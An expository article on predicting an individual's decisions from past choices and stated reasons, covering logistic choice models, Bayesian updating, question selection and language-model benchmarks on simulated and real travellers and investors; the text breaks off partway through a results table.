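# Predicting a person's decisions from past choices and stated reasons

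## What is being predicted, and from what?

Preference prediction uses a record of a particular person's past choices to forecast what that person will choose next. Online shops and recommender systems have long done this with clicks, purchases and ratings. Software assistants that act for someone need it too, because an assistant that books a flight without asking has to guess which flight its owner would have taken. People who talk to such an assistant also leave remarks about why they chose as they did, which click records do not contain.

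Suppose an assistant has a record of eight occasions on which a traveller chose one of three flights. She added notes to some of her picks, saying, for example, that she had a meeting at nine or that she dreads changing planes. The assistant must now predict which of three new flights she will pick. Her eight picks, together with the flights she passed over, are her *choice history*, and the notes are her *stated reasons*. Her ninth pick is a *held-out decision*, which stays hidden from the assistant until it has made its prediction. The open question is how much more accurate the prediction becomes when the assistant has the notes as well as the picks.

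### The task in symbols

Researchers already use a laboratory version of this case without the notes. In one version, from *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025), a simulated traveller and an assistant go through five rounds. Each round offers three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant recommends one and then learns which one the traveller wanted. After every round, the researchers test the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights without giving feedback.

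Call an option x and describe it by numbers, one for each feature. The traveller's preferences are a list of weights θ, again one for each feature, and the assistant never has direct access to them. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, write the value of a flight as a weighted sum:

U(x, θ) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ + θ₄x₄

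Each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and the traveller's choice c is the flight with the highest U. Four features with five possible weights each give 625 combinations. Qiu and colleagues leave out the one in which every weight is zero and simulate the other 624 travellers.

One of their example rounds offers a flight of 10 hours 15 minutes with two stops for $100, a non-stop flight of 4 hours 24 minutes for $750, and a flight of 7 hours 13 minutes with one stop for $370. If duration and price are each rescaled so that the lowest of the three values is 0 and the highest is 1, a traveller with weights of −1 on duration, −0.5 on price and 0 on everything else would score the flights −1, −0.5 and about −0.69. She would take the non-stop flight, as would a traveller who minded only the stops.

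Notes add one more symbol, r, for a stated reason. A history of n choices is then (c₁, r₁), …, (cₙ, rₙ), where each c comes with the options that were on offer and any r may be blank. From this and a new set of options the predictor produces a probability for each possible next choice:

P(cₙ₊₁ | new options, c₁, r₁, …, cₙ, rₙ)

For the traveller, n is 8, a realistic size. Joshi, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds*, gave their models eight past answers per person and found that answers beyond the eighth helped less. A predictor may estimate θ first and use it to guess, or it may guess directly from the history. The simulated travellers keep the same θ throughout and never choose against it by mistake, but no one should assume either of a real traveller.

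### Reasons, self-descriptions and statements of intent

Studies often mix several kinds of statements that bear on a person's later choice. A stated reason explains a particular choice the person has already made ("I took the early one because of the meeting"). A general self-description is about the person's tastes or character, not a particular choice ("I'm careful with money"). A statement of intent announces the decision being predicted ("I'll take the morning flight").

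When people talk naturally, they often mix requests for a particular option with statements of general preference. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, gave paid participants a hidden set of flight preferences and had them write to a partner who did the booking. One participant wrote "i like the flight that is $64", which identifies a single flight and reveals little else. Another wrote "anything but american", which applies to every future booking. Many messages did some of both, such as "one stop that is short", which picks out a flight and also reveals part of a general preference. None of these messages explains a past choice, though all of them could easily be classed as reasons.

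Survey data also mix these kinds of evidence. Joshi and colleagues used written reasons for past answers, but some of those answers were self-descriptions, such as whether "interested in visiting other countries" describes the respondent well. A reason for such an answer explains a self-description, not a choice. Most of the reasons were also *machine-written*, meaning that a model made them up without asking the respondent. Only a pilot with 100 people collected reasons from the respondents themselves. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) uses two other kinds of evidence, people's Facebook posts and their scores on a personality questionnaire. The scores amount to a self-description in numbers. The posts are ordinary writing, so a model has to infer the person's character from them.

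Statements of intent need the most care because they can look like the answer to the prediction problem. In *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 people played a repeated game with AI agents and could talk before each round. A player who said "I will cooperate" was announcing a plan but also trying to win the agent's cooperation, and players did the opposite after 27.6% of such announcements. People have less motive to mislead when they forecast how much they will like something. In *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), people guessed how they would rate films before rating them. After the researchers removed whatever a recommender's data could predict from both the guesses and the ratings, what remained of the two still correlated at 0.45. This is a strong result for self-forecasts, but it isn't evidence that an explanation of last month's film choice would help, because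 the guess is already a direct answer to the question the predictor is trying to answer.

Economists use the term *stated preference* for a preference that researchers learn by asking a person directly instead of watching her choose. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) lists two common problems with asking: people may not answer honestly, and the wording of the question can sway them. Both problems also apply to stated reasons, but a person can state a preference without having made a choice to explain.

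### Language models as predictors

Most recent work on this problem uses language models, which are programs that learn from a large collection of text to predict the next word. A model stores what it learns in its *weights*, internal numbers that training adjusts after each example to make the correct next word more likely. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions, so that it can be used as an assistant.

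There are two main ways to make such a model predict one person's choices. *Fine-tuning* changes the model's weights by training it further on texts collected for a purpose, such as records of travellers and the flights they took. *In-context prediction* leaves the weights unchanged and puts the person's history in the prompt, the text that the model receives as input. *Value of Information* (2026) prints such a prompt for the flight task. The prompt contains an instruction to infer fixed preferences, earlier sets of three flights with the traveller's pick after each, and a new set without a pick. It ends just before the number of the best flight, so the model's next word is the prediction.

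The model's probabilities for the candidate words "1", "2" and "3" also supply the P in the formula above. Zhang and colleagues read probabilities off answer letters in the same way. They ran every question twice, swapping the letters the second time, and averaged the two results, because a model may give a letter a higher probability whatever answer it stands for.

A *reward model* takes a request and a candidate response and returns a score for how much people would like the response. Developers use these scores to train assistants. Researchers test a reward model on pairs of responses by counting how often it gives the higher score to the one the person preferred. A standard reward model has no input for who is asking, so its scores reflect what people in general prefer unless someone adds information about the individual.

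### Scores and baselines

*Accuracy* is the share of held-out decisions in which the person chose the option the predictor ranked highest. With three flights to choose from, random guessing is right a third of the time. *Log loss* is −ln p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to the option the person chose. A probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of 1.61. Lower is better, and confident mistakes produce large losses. Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*), which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities she really holds.

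*AUC* (area under the curve) applies to yes-or-no decisions. It is the probability that a random "yes" case receives a higher score than a random "no" case, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. In the game that Zhang and colleagues studied, 96% of the statements announced cooperation, so a player's statement alone was little help in distinguishing cooperative rounds from the others, with an AUC of 0.55. Overall accuracy can hide opposite changes within the data. When the models in the same study received the dialogue as well as the earlier decisions, overall accuracy barely changed, because it rose where players kept their word and fell where they broke it.

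Because the preferences in the flight task are artificial, Tsvilodub and colleagues can also compute what an ideal reasoner would recommend from the same evidence. They score agreement with that reasoner separately from agreement with the traveller. The two scores differ because even an ideal reasoner can guess wrong when it has little evidence. With real people, predictions can only be compared with the person's own choice.

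A good score can come from what is known about people in general (the *population prior*), the person's own choices, or the person's stated reasons. A good score that comes from the population prior is easy to mistake for knowledge of the individual. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* notes that models without special training often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. That rule will correctly predict what many travellers choose, even though it uses no information about any particular traveller.

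In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested how well such general knowledge predicts a person's answers. They built each "digital twin" by putting one person's answers to more than 500 questions in a language model's prompt. The twins and the people then answered the same new questions in 19 studies. Accuracy here means closeness on the answer scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 gets 0.833. The correlation column shows whether the twins' answers differed from one another in the way the people's did.

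| What the predictor had | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A language model, no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The same model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The same model with the person's full answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model's accuracy of 0.748 is only slightly better than the 0.734 it got without knowing whom it was predicting. The correlations show a larger benefit from the personal data, though 0.197 is still low. Di Cursi and colleagues had the same problem with personality scores. Their models did better on people near the middle of the scale than on people at the ends, as one would expect of a predictor that stays close to the average.

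Reward models also benefit from general taste. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of good responses that differed mainly in whether they met one user's criteria. With no information about the user, the best reward model picked the right response in up to 75.94% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers attributed this to a partial overlap between personal criteria and general taste. Adding the user's past questions to the input lowered the scores.

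The quantity to look for is therefore the *added value of reasons*, which is how much better a predictor scores when it has a person's stated reasons as well as their past choices. Measuring it requires running the same predictor on the same choice history twice, once without the reasons (the *choices-only baseline*) and once with them, and scoring both runs on the same held-out decisions.

To measure what stated reasons add, everything else given to the model has to stay the same. In a pilot by Joshi and colleagues, GPT-4 predicted 48.5% of new answers from demographic facts, past answers and people's own written reasons. Without the reasons it predicted 39.4%, about 9 points fewer. With past answers alone it predicted 21.5%, but the 27-point gap between that and the full set also includes the effect of the demographic facts. The 9-point gain could still have other explanations, for instance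 that any extra text about the person would have helped.

A model's score without personal data can also be a poor measure of the population prior. In the same study's main experiment, GPT-4 scored 20.6% without personal data, below the much smaller Mistral 7B's 32.1%, because it often declined to give an opinion.

### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to. A correct guess about the ninth flight is only part of that, because what a person does can differ from what she wants. In an experiment in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), people watched an agent choose a donut shop more often than the alternative. They also considered how the agent planned its route, so they did not simply conclude that it valued donuts most. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient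 to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that one cannot infer what a person wants from behaviour alone without assuming something about how rational that person is.

The other concern is predicting choices in new situations. Armstrong and Mindermann note that researchers often prefer learning a person's goals to copying her behaviour when a system has to work in a new environment. Eight short flights within one country are weak evidence of whether she would take an overnight train, and a system that has only learned to repeat those choices has no basis for predicting this one.

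Lin and colleagues give an example of how words might help. A customer asks for "the JetBlue flight", which happens to be expensive. The booking alone suggests that she likes expensive JetBlue flights. But she specified only the airline, so she may still prefer to pay less, and the system needs to account for that when next week's JetBlue flights have different prices.

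## What can a short list of choices reveal about a person?

A predictor can learn from a choice only if it assumes some link between what people want and what they pick. The simulated travellers described above always take the flight with the highest value. If a predictor assumed the same of a real person, a single careless booking could make it permanently rule out her true preferences. Most models therefore allow for mistakes and assume only that people pick an option more often the better it is for them.

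### From preferences to choices and back

The usual formula is the *logistic choice model*, which also goes by the name Bradley–Terry. For a choice between two options a and b, it gives

P(a over b) = σ(θ·(φ(a) − φ(b))), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

φ(a) stands for the numbers that describe option a, and θ for the person's weights, as before. The dot product multiplies each difference between the options by its weight and adds up the results. This sum is option a's advantage in value, and σ turns it into the probability that the person chooses a. An advantage of 0 gives 0.5, an advantage of 2.2 gives 0.9, and a disadvantage of 2.2 gives 0.1. With three or more options, the probability of choosing one is its e^U divided by the sum of e^U over all the options, where U is an option's value.

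The model runs from preferences to choices, and a predictor needs to go the other way. Bayes' rule does this:

P(θ | c) = P(c | θ) × P(θ) / P(c)

P(θ) is the predictor's belief that the person has weights θ before it sees the choice c. P(c | θ), the *likelihood*, is the chance that someone with those weights would make that choice. P(c) is the chance of the choice averaged over all the weights the person might have. P(θ | c) is the updated belief, which becomes the starting belief for the next choice.

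Suppose a traveller cares mainly about price, mainly about duration, or about both equally, and the predictor gives each possibility a probability of 1/3. Flights differ by one step in cheapness, one step in speed, or both. With the weights in the table below, a flight that is both cheaper and faster has an advantage of 3 for all three kinds of traveller, so each would pick it about 95% of the time. If she picks that flight, the probabilities therefore stay at 1/3.

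A choice between a cheap, slow flight and a dear, fast one is different. She takes the cheap one.

| She cares | Weights on cheapness and speed | Belief before | Likelihood of her choice | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mainly about price | 2.6 and 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| mainly about duration | 0.4 and 2.6 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| about both equally | 1.5 and 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

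Before this choice, the predicted chance that she would take the cheap flight was the average of the likelihoods, 0.50. For the next such choice, it is 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.07 × 0.1 + 0.33 × 0.5, or about 0.71. A second cheap booking raises it to 0.80 and a third to 0.84. It can never pass 0.9, because even the price-minded traveller sometimes takes the fast flight. If she takes the fast flight on her second booking instead, the prediction returns to 0.50, but the probability that she cares about price and speed equally has risen from 0.33 to 0.58.

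People seem to reason about one another in much the same way. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) asked students to rank 47 choices between bags of sweets by how strongly each suggested a liking for one sweet, X. The logistic model and Bayes' rule produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking. Taking X alone when four other single sweets were on offer ranked as the strongest evidence. Taking a bag of four sweets that included X over a bag with one other sweet was weak evidence, since almost anyone would take the bigger bag. A rule based only on how likely a lover of X would be to make each choice, ignoring how likely everyone else would be to make it, gave a correlation of −0.51 with the students' ranking.

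Even small children consider the options a person rejected. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) applied the same kind of model to an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs out of a box. The children then had two chances to pick the toy that the puppet liked. Although the puppet took the same five discs each time, the children picked the red disc an average of 0.96 times when the box had held only red discs, 1.29 times when half the toys were red discs, and 1.67 times when only 18% were. A choice history that lists purchases without the rejected options therefore loses much of the evidence about what a person prefers.

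### Why one choice fits many preferences

The predictor knew the only two ways in which the traveller in the table could differ from others. Real options usually differ in many features at once. The expensive JetBlue booking, for instance, could reflect a preference for the airline, the departure time or the direct route.

The three flights from the earlier example show that a single choice can fit many different preferences. If departure time is ignored and duration, stops and price each get one of the same five weights, there are 125 possible travellers. The non-stop flight, which was the fastest and most expensive, is the best choice for 53 of them. Nineteen of those 53 don't mind long flights or even prefer them, and they choose the non-stop flight because they dislike stops or like paying more.

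Each additional choice can rule out some of the preferences a person might have, but a short list still leaves many possible. Lin and colleagues describe each flight by eight features, and a traveller can give each feature one of five weights, which makes 390,625 possible combinations of weights. Eight choices among three flights can produce only 6,561 different records, so many combinations must lead to the same record, even if travellers never make mistakes.

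One remedy is a population prior, a starting guess based on other people's choices, which the person's own few choices then adjust. Market researchers have used such priors for decades because their surveys ask each customer too few questions to estimate that customer's weights separately. *Hierarchical Bayes Models* (Allenby, Rossi and McCulloch, 2005) describes a telephone survey in which 946 bank customers each compared between 13 and 17 pairs of credit cards. The model has 14 weights per customer, which are assumed to follow a bell curve across the population. The curve's centre depends on age, income and gender, and the model estimates the curve and each customer's weights together.

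The prior also lets an answer about one feature inform the estimate for another. In the bank survey, customers who placed a high value on a low annual fee tended to mind an out-of-state bank less, so an answer about fees shifts the estimate for a location question the customer was never asked. To test how few answers such a model needs, Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues (1996), in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, deleted some of their respondents' answers at random. The model could still estimate each person's weights when too few answers remained to estimate them from that person's answers alone.

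These estimates are still uncertain. For one bank customer picked at random, Allenby and colleagues found that a wide range of values remained plausible for each weight they plotted, and they warn that using only the single best estimate leads to overconfident predictions. A population prior also pulls estimates for unusual people towards the average. Suppose that 70% of travellers care mainly about price, 10% mainly about duration and 20% about both. When a new traveller takes the expensive, fast flight, the predicted chance that she will take the cheap one next time falls to 0.47, but it would have fallen to 0.29 if the three groups had been assumed equally common.

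Lucas and colleagues argue that relying on what is common can still be rational when evidence is scarce. They discuss an experiment in which an adult showed delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then asked a child for food. Broccoli made up 12.5% of the offers from 14-month-olds and 69% of those from 18-month-olds. In their model, the assumption that everyone likes the same things is the better explanation when there are few observations, because it is simpler and fits them nearly as well as the assumption that tastes differ. Once enough people have chosen differently, the assumption that tastes differ becomes the better explanation.

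The other remedy is to restrict the number of features. One way is to design options that differ in only a few. The two credit cards in each of the bank's comparisons differed in only two attributes, so the reason for a choice had to lie in one of those two. This works in a survey, but an assistant that learns from ordinary bookings can't control which flights are offered.

One can also restrict which features the model receives. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained models on comparisons between movements of simulated robots. For a robot arm that had to reach a target, the comparisons depended only on its distance from the target and the effort it used. When the model also received joint angles and speeds, it learned to reward some of these, and the arm that followed its scores folded up and spun. Removing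 the irrelevant features greatly improved the arm's behaviour. The researchers could remove them safely because they had written the true reward. The study also found that hiding relevant features can do harm, and someone who drops departure time from a model of a real traveller may be dropping the thing she cares about most.

### Choosing the next question

An assistant that may ask questions does not have to wait for a revealing choice to turn up. It can offer the traveller a pair of flights and ask which she would take. A standard way to pick the pair is by *expected information gain*, the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about her weights. Researchers measure uncertainty by *entropy*, H, which is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible outcomes. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. For a question with answer y,

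information gain = H(y) − average over θ of H(y | θ)

H(y) measures how uncertain her answer is now. The average subtracted from it measures how uncertain her answer would still be if the predictor had her exact weights. A good question therefore has an answer that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict with those weights.

At the start of the worked example, asking a traveller to choose between the cheap, slow flight and the expensive, fast one has a gain of 0.35 bits. If one flight is both cheaper and faster, the question has a gain of 0 because all three kinds of traveller would give the same answer. A choice between two identical flights also has a gain of 0, even though the answer is unpredictable, because every traveller would choose at random.

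*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) also shows that a question with an uncertain answer can reveal little about a person. Its example is a guessing game about a hidden celebrity. Whether the celebrity prefers thrash metal to death metal is very uncertain, but knowing who the celebrity is would hardly help one predict the answer. The uncertainty would fall only from 0.89 bits to 0.88, so asking the question gains just 0.01 bits of information about the celebrity's identity. Asking whether the celebrity is European gains 0.80 bits. When language models asked simulated users about their taste in films, picking the question with the most uncertain answer worked no better than letting the model choose questions freely.

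The best question changes as the predictor learns. After the traveller has taken the cheap flight once, the expected gain from another question of the same kind is only 0.22 bits. A harder trade, with twice as much extra time for the same saving, has a gain of 0.40 bits because it separates people who care mainly about price from people who care about both price and time. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) derives a general version of this rule for a model that represents a person's taste as a point in space. If the predictor's belief about that point is a bell curve, the first term of the gain is largest when the midpoint between the two options lies at the current best estimate, where the predictor considers both answers equally likely.

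Some weights hardly matter for future decisions, so learning as much as possible about all of them may be the wrong aim. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) asks doctors to compare possible treatment outcomes. It scores each question by how much the answer should reveal about the quantity researchers want to estimate, averaged over the patients they want to apply it to. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) uses a similar measure for new users, favouring questions whose answers should make the user's other preferences easier to predict.

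Questions also take up the person's time. Under *Value of Information*, the assistant asks a question only if the expected improvement in its decision outweighs the burden of asking. Suppose the assistant must next book either a cheap, slow flight or an expensive, fast one for the traveller who has taken the cheap one once. It would book the cheap flight, with a 0.71 probability of being right. If it asked the harder question and she chose speed, that probability would drop to 0.52, and it would still book the cheap flight. The question therefore has an information gain of 0.40 bits but would not improve this booking.

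### When even complete behaviour is not enough

The ambiguity so far came from having too few choices, or from options that differed in too many ways. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an ambiguity that remains however much one observes. They imagine an observer who knows a person's *policy*, meaning what she would do in every situation. The observer wants to split the policy into a *reward function*, which states how much the person wants each thing, and a *planner*, the decision procedure that turns her wants into actions. The planner includes all her skill and mistakes.

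Many pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy. Take a traveller who always books the cheapest flight. She may want to save money and be good at it, or she may want to spend as much as possible and be so bad at it that she always does the opposite. In general, reversing both the person's wants and the planner leaves the policy unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. They add that, whatever a system then does on the person's behalf, the result is at least half as bad as the worst possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

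The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Any pair that fits must reproduce the policy, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. They then build three absurd pairs that need only that program and a few extra lines:

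- a person who wants nothing and simply follows the policy;
- a person whose only want is to do whatever the policy prescribes, and who does it perfectly;
- a person who wants to do anything except what the policy prescribes, and who fails every time.

All three are among the simplest pairs that fit. In a short talk on the result, Armstrong gives "humans are fully rational" as a typical simple explanation of human behaviour, which implies that nobody has ever made a bad decision.

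The argument works only if the sensible pair, with the wants and weaknesses that people would recognise in her, is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this but do not prove it. They argue that a sensible pair must contain a lot of detail about human error, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also note that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as a mistake, and that even one person's view differs between occasions.

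This step is open to doubt, because the shortest program for her policy might work by way of her real wants and habits, which would make the sensible pair about as simple as any other. Either way, the reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one, so simplicity cannot determine whether she wants to save money or spend it.

### Assumptions about error, and what prediction needs

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. People evidently make such assumptions all the time, since they often agree on what someone else wants and when she is being foolish. One assumption in the logistic choice model is that people pick the better option more often than the worse one, so under this model a traveller who nearly always takes the cheap flight cannot secretly prefer high fares. Another is that mistakes are random and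 become rarer as the difference in value between the options grows.

The logistic model can go wrong when mistakes follow a pattern, as real mistakes often do. A traveller who does not know that a cheap airline serves her route will book the expensive one every time, and the model will wrongly estimate that she prefers it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* therefore adds false beliefs and other known weaknesses to the model of how people choose, then uses it to infer preferences from choices. Related work that Armstrong and Mindermann review estimates a person's preferences together with specific flaws, such as short-sighted planning. A better list of flaws improves the inference, but the list has to come from a source other than the choices.

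A system that only has to predict avoids much of this difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can predict the person perfectly from the outset, and every pair of preferences and decision method that fits her policy gives the same predictions. She will book the cheapest flight whether she loves saving money or hates it and always fails to spend. The difference matters to an assistant meant to improve on her decisions, because it would have to know which of her choices were mistakes.

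A real predictor has only a few of her choices, and explanations that fit all of them can still lead to different predictions about the next one. This matters more when the next situation is less like the earlier ones. Tien and colleagues tested this on three robot tasks. After training on 52,326 comparisons, their models picked the preferred movement in 93% to 98% of new comparisons of the same kind. When robots then searched for the movements the models scored highest, they ended up in situations that the comparisons had not covered. They succeeded in 10%, 60% and 1% of attempts on the three tasks, while robots trained on the true reward succeeded in 83%, 99% and 97%.

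The task with the 60% success rate was feeding a person with a spoon. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached from the front, so moving it toward the back of the person's head brought it closer to the mouth. The model learned to reward movement in that direction, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

A person's past choices can fit more than one explanation. If all the cheap flights in a traveller's record left early, a preference for low fares and a preference for early departures predict the same bookings until an airline offers a cheap evening flight. Her choice then would help to separate the two explanations, as might her stated reason for taking the early flights.

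## How well do language models learn a person from choices alone?

The flight task has only 624 possible travellers, so a computer can apply Bayes' rule exactly. Qiu and colleagues built a learner that does this, starting with the same probability for every set of preferences. On new sets of flights, it predicts the traveller's choice correctly 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. No predictor that has only the traveller's past choices can do better on average, so these figures are the highest average accuracy a language model could reach from the same information.

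### Putting the history in the prompt

The simplest way to use a language model is in-context prediction. Qiu and colleagues tested eight models this way, and five of them appear here. They also asked people to play the assistant for 48 of the simulated travellers.

| Predictor | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
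| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Exact Bayesian learner | 58% | 81% |

Random guessing scores 33%. Five of the eight models gained three points or less between the first round and the fifth. Llama 3 70B gained 13 points, but that only brought it to the Bayesian learner's score after one round. Asking models to reason step by step, giving them the flights as bare numbers and extending the conversations to 30 rounds didn't help much.

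Those models date from 2024 and 2025. Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, tested newer ones, namely GPT-5 and the versions of Gemini and Claude that were current at the time. Their simulated investors divide 100 units of money between two assets. One of two equally likely events will happen, and each asset pays out in only one of them. An investor who cares only about the average return puts everything into the cheaper asset, while one who dislikes risk buys some of both. The value of a portfolio is

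U = [u(better outcome) + (1 + β) × u(worse outcome)] / (2 + β)

The function u gives the value of an amount of money. It flattens as the amount grows, and the investor's *risk aversion*, ρ, sets how quickly it flattens. The investor's *disappointment aversion*, β, sets how much extra weight the worse outcome gets. At β = 0 the two outcomes count equally, as in standard economic theory, and at β = 0.9 the worse one gets about 66% of the weight.

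The prompt held a table of 1, 5, 25 or 125 past choices, and the model had to divide the money in 25 new problems. For an investor with fairly typical values of ρ and β, GPT-5's recommendations were on average within 5% of the best ones after five choices, and no closer after 125. The researchers then estimated which values of ρ and β best explained GPT-5's recommendations. As the history grew, the estimates of ρ moved towards the investor's true value, but the estimates of β stayed at zero, which means GPT-5 treated the investor as giving both outcomes equal weight, as standard theory assumes. With no history, it recommended whatever maximised the expected return.

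When given a single past choice, GPT-5 sometimes copied that choice's pattern and put nearly all the money into the more expensive asset. No sensible investor would do this, because swapping the two amounts would offer the same chances for less money.

Claude recovered both ρ and β for most kinds of investor, while Gemini improved mainly for investors with strong disappointment aversion. Three standard machine-learning methods also kept improving as the table grew, so the choices did contain the information that GPT-5 failed to extract. However, these comparisons mostly measure how much the error shrank between 5 and 125 choices, which can favor methods that start with large errors because they have more room to improve.

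A model may also learn something about a person and then fail to use it. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open models 50 film ratings, one at a time, from a simulated user who belonged to one of four types. Anonymous labels replaced the film titles, so the models could not rely on general knowledge about films. The models had to give probabilities for the user's type and for the user's rating of another film. The paper scored each answer by its distance from the exact Bayesian answer, from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap). The largest Llama model, with 70 billion weights, was closer than the smallest, with 3 billion, on the user's type (45 points away against 61), but further away on the new rating (53 against 28).

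Part of that rise may come from the test. The prompt gave only the average rating that each type gives a film, while the Bayesian learner had the full spread of ratings. A model that puts most of its probability on the average rating will therefore seem wrong when compared with the learner, which spreads its probability over several ratings. But when the question included the model's own best guess about the type, some models predicted the rating better, which suggests that they had not been fully using that guess.

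Qiu and colleagues found a similar gap in the flight task. They asked the model to rate the simulated traveller's preference for each feature from 1 to 5, then calculated the best flight from those ratings. The calculated recommendations were generally better than the ones the model gave directly.

### Training a model to update its guesses

Fine-tuning can improve both steps. Qiu and colleagues generated ten five-round conversations for each of the 624 travellers and trained three small models to reproduce the assistant's turns. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the traveller wanted. In the other, the assistant was the Bayesian learner, whose recommendations were often wrong, especially in early rounds. The table gives accuracy after five rounds with simulated travellers.

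| Model | No extra training | Trained on right answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training on Bayesian guesses works better than training on right answers because each guess depends only on evidence already in the conversation, which gives the model a rule it can learn. In an early round, the right answer depends on preferences that the conversation has not yet revealed, so the model cannot work it out. Enough right answers should in principle lead to the same rule, because log loss is lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities, but ten conversations per traveller were apparently too few.

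Training Gemma on Bayesian guesses about flights also made it more accurate on tasks outside the training data. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on simulated hotel bookings, and from 54% to 73% on a shopping task with real products and simulated customers. Unlike the original Gemma, the trained models learned more from informative choices, such as those between flights that differ in a single feature.

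A model could imitate the Bayesian learner's answers without forming any beliefs about the traveller. In an October 2026 follow-up, Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for such beliefs inside three versions of Gemma. They trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a model's internal activity, to recover the probability of each possible preference. In the version trained on Bayesian guesses, the probabilities recovered from the middle layers were close to the Bayesian learner's. The match was weaker in the version trained on right answers, and the probes recovered almost nothing from the original version.

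The two trained versions also made different mistakes. When the version trained on Bayesian guesses missed the Bayesian learner's recommendation, it gave an average probability of 52% to the learner's second choice and 17% to its last. The version trained on right answers gave them 48% and 26%.

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also changed the internal activity directly. They copied beliefs from the version trained on Bayesian guesses into the version trained on right answers. The second version then agreed with the Bayesian learner more often, though still less often than the first. It also held more information about the traveller than its recommendations reflected. Training on Bayesian guesses had therefore improved both what the model inferred and how it used those inferences to make recommendations.

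### From simulated people to real ones

The simulated travellers and investors always chose according to their own preferences. Qiu and colleagues also tested the same models on 500 real people, who rated how much they cared about each feature of a flight and then chose one flight from each of five sets of three.

Models that were not fine-tuned predicted well after seeing just one choice, but further choices did not improve their predictions. The researchers attribute the early accuracy to the models' prior assumptions about people in general, since many people do prefer cheap flights. The fine-tuned models did improve from round to round, but those trained on Bayesian guesses clearly outperformed the original models in only some model families.

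Every predictor, including the exact Bayesian learner, did much worse on real people than on simulated ones. The models fine-tuned to imitate that learner did better than it on real people, probably because one careless pick can make the learner rule out a person's true preferences, whereas its imitators had learned a less rigid version of the rule. Qiu and colleagues trace the lower scores to choices that did not fit the participants' own ratings. Among people whose choices fitted their ratings perfectly, the model trained on Bayesian guesses did much better than the original model. The other participants' ratings may have been wrong as easily as their choices.

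Explicit updating has also done better than in-context prediction on real people's choices. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) compared the two on seven datasets, including the credit-card survey described earlier. Six contain survey answers about hypothetical options, and the seventh records actual trips in London. Both methods used the language model Qwen3-32B with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and both used the same facts about each person, such as age and income.

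For in-context prediction, the prompt also contained the person's earlier choices, and the language model gave a probability for each new option. For explicit updating, the language model only estimated the person's trade-offs, such as how much she would pay to save an hour of travel, without receiving her earlier choices. The researchers converted these estimates into starting weights for a logistic choice model and used Bayes' rule to update the weights after each choice.

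The next table shows accuracy before either method had any of the person's own choices. It also includes a learner with no starting information and one whose prior came from other people's choices in the same survey.

| Dataset | No information | In-context prediction | Language model's starting weights | Prior from other people's choices |
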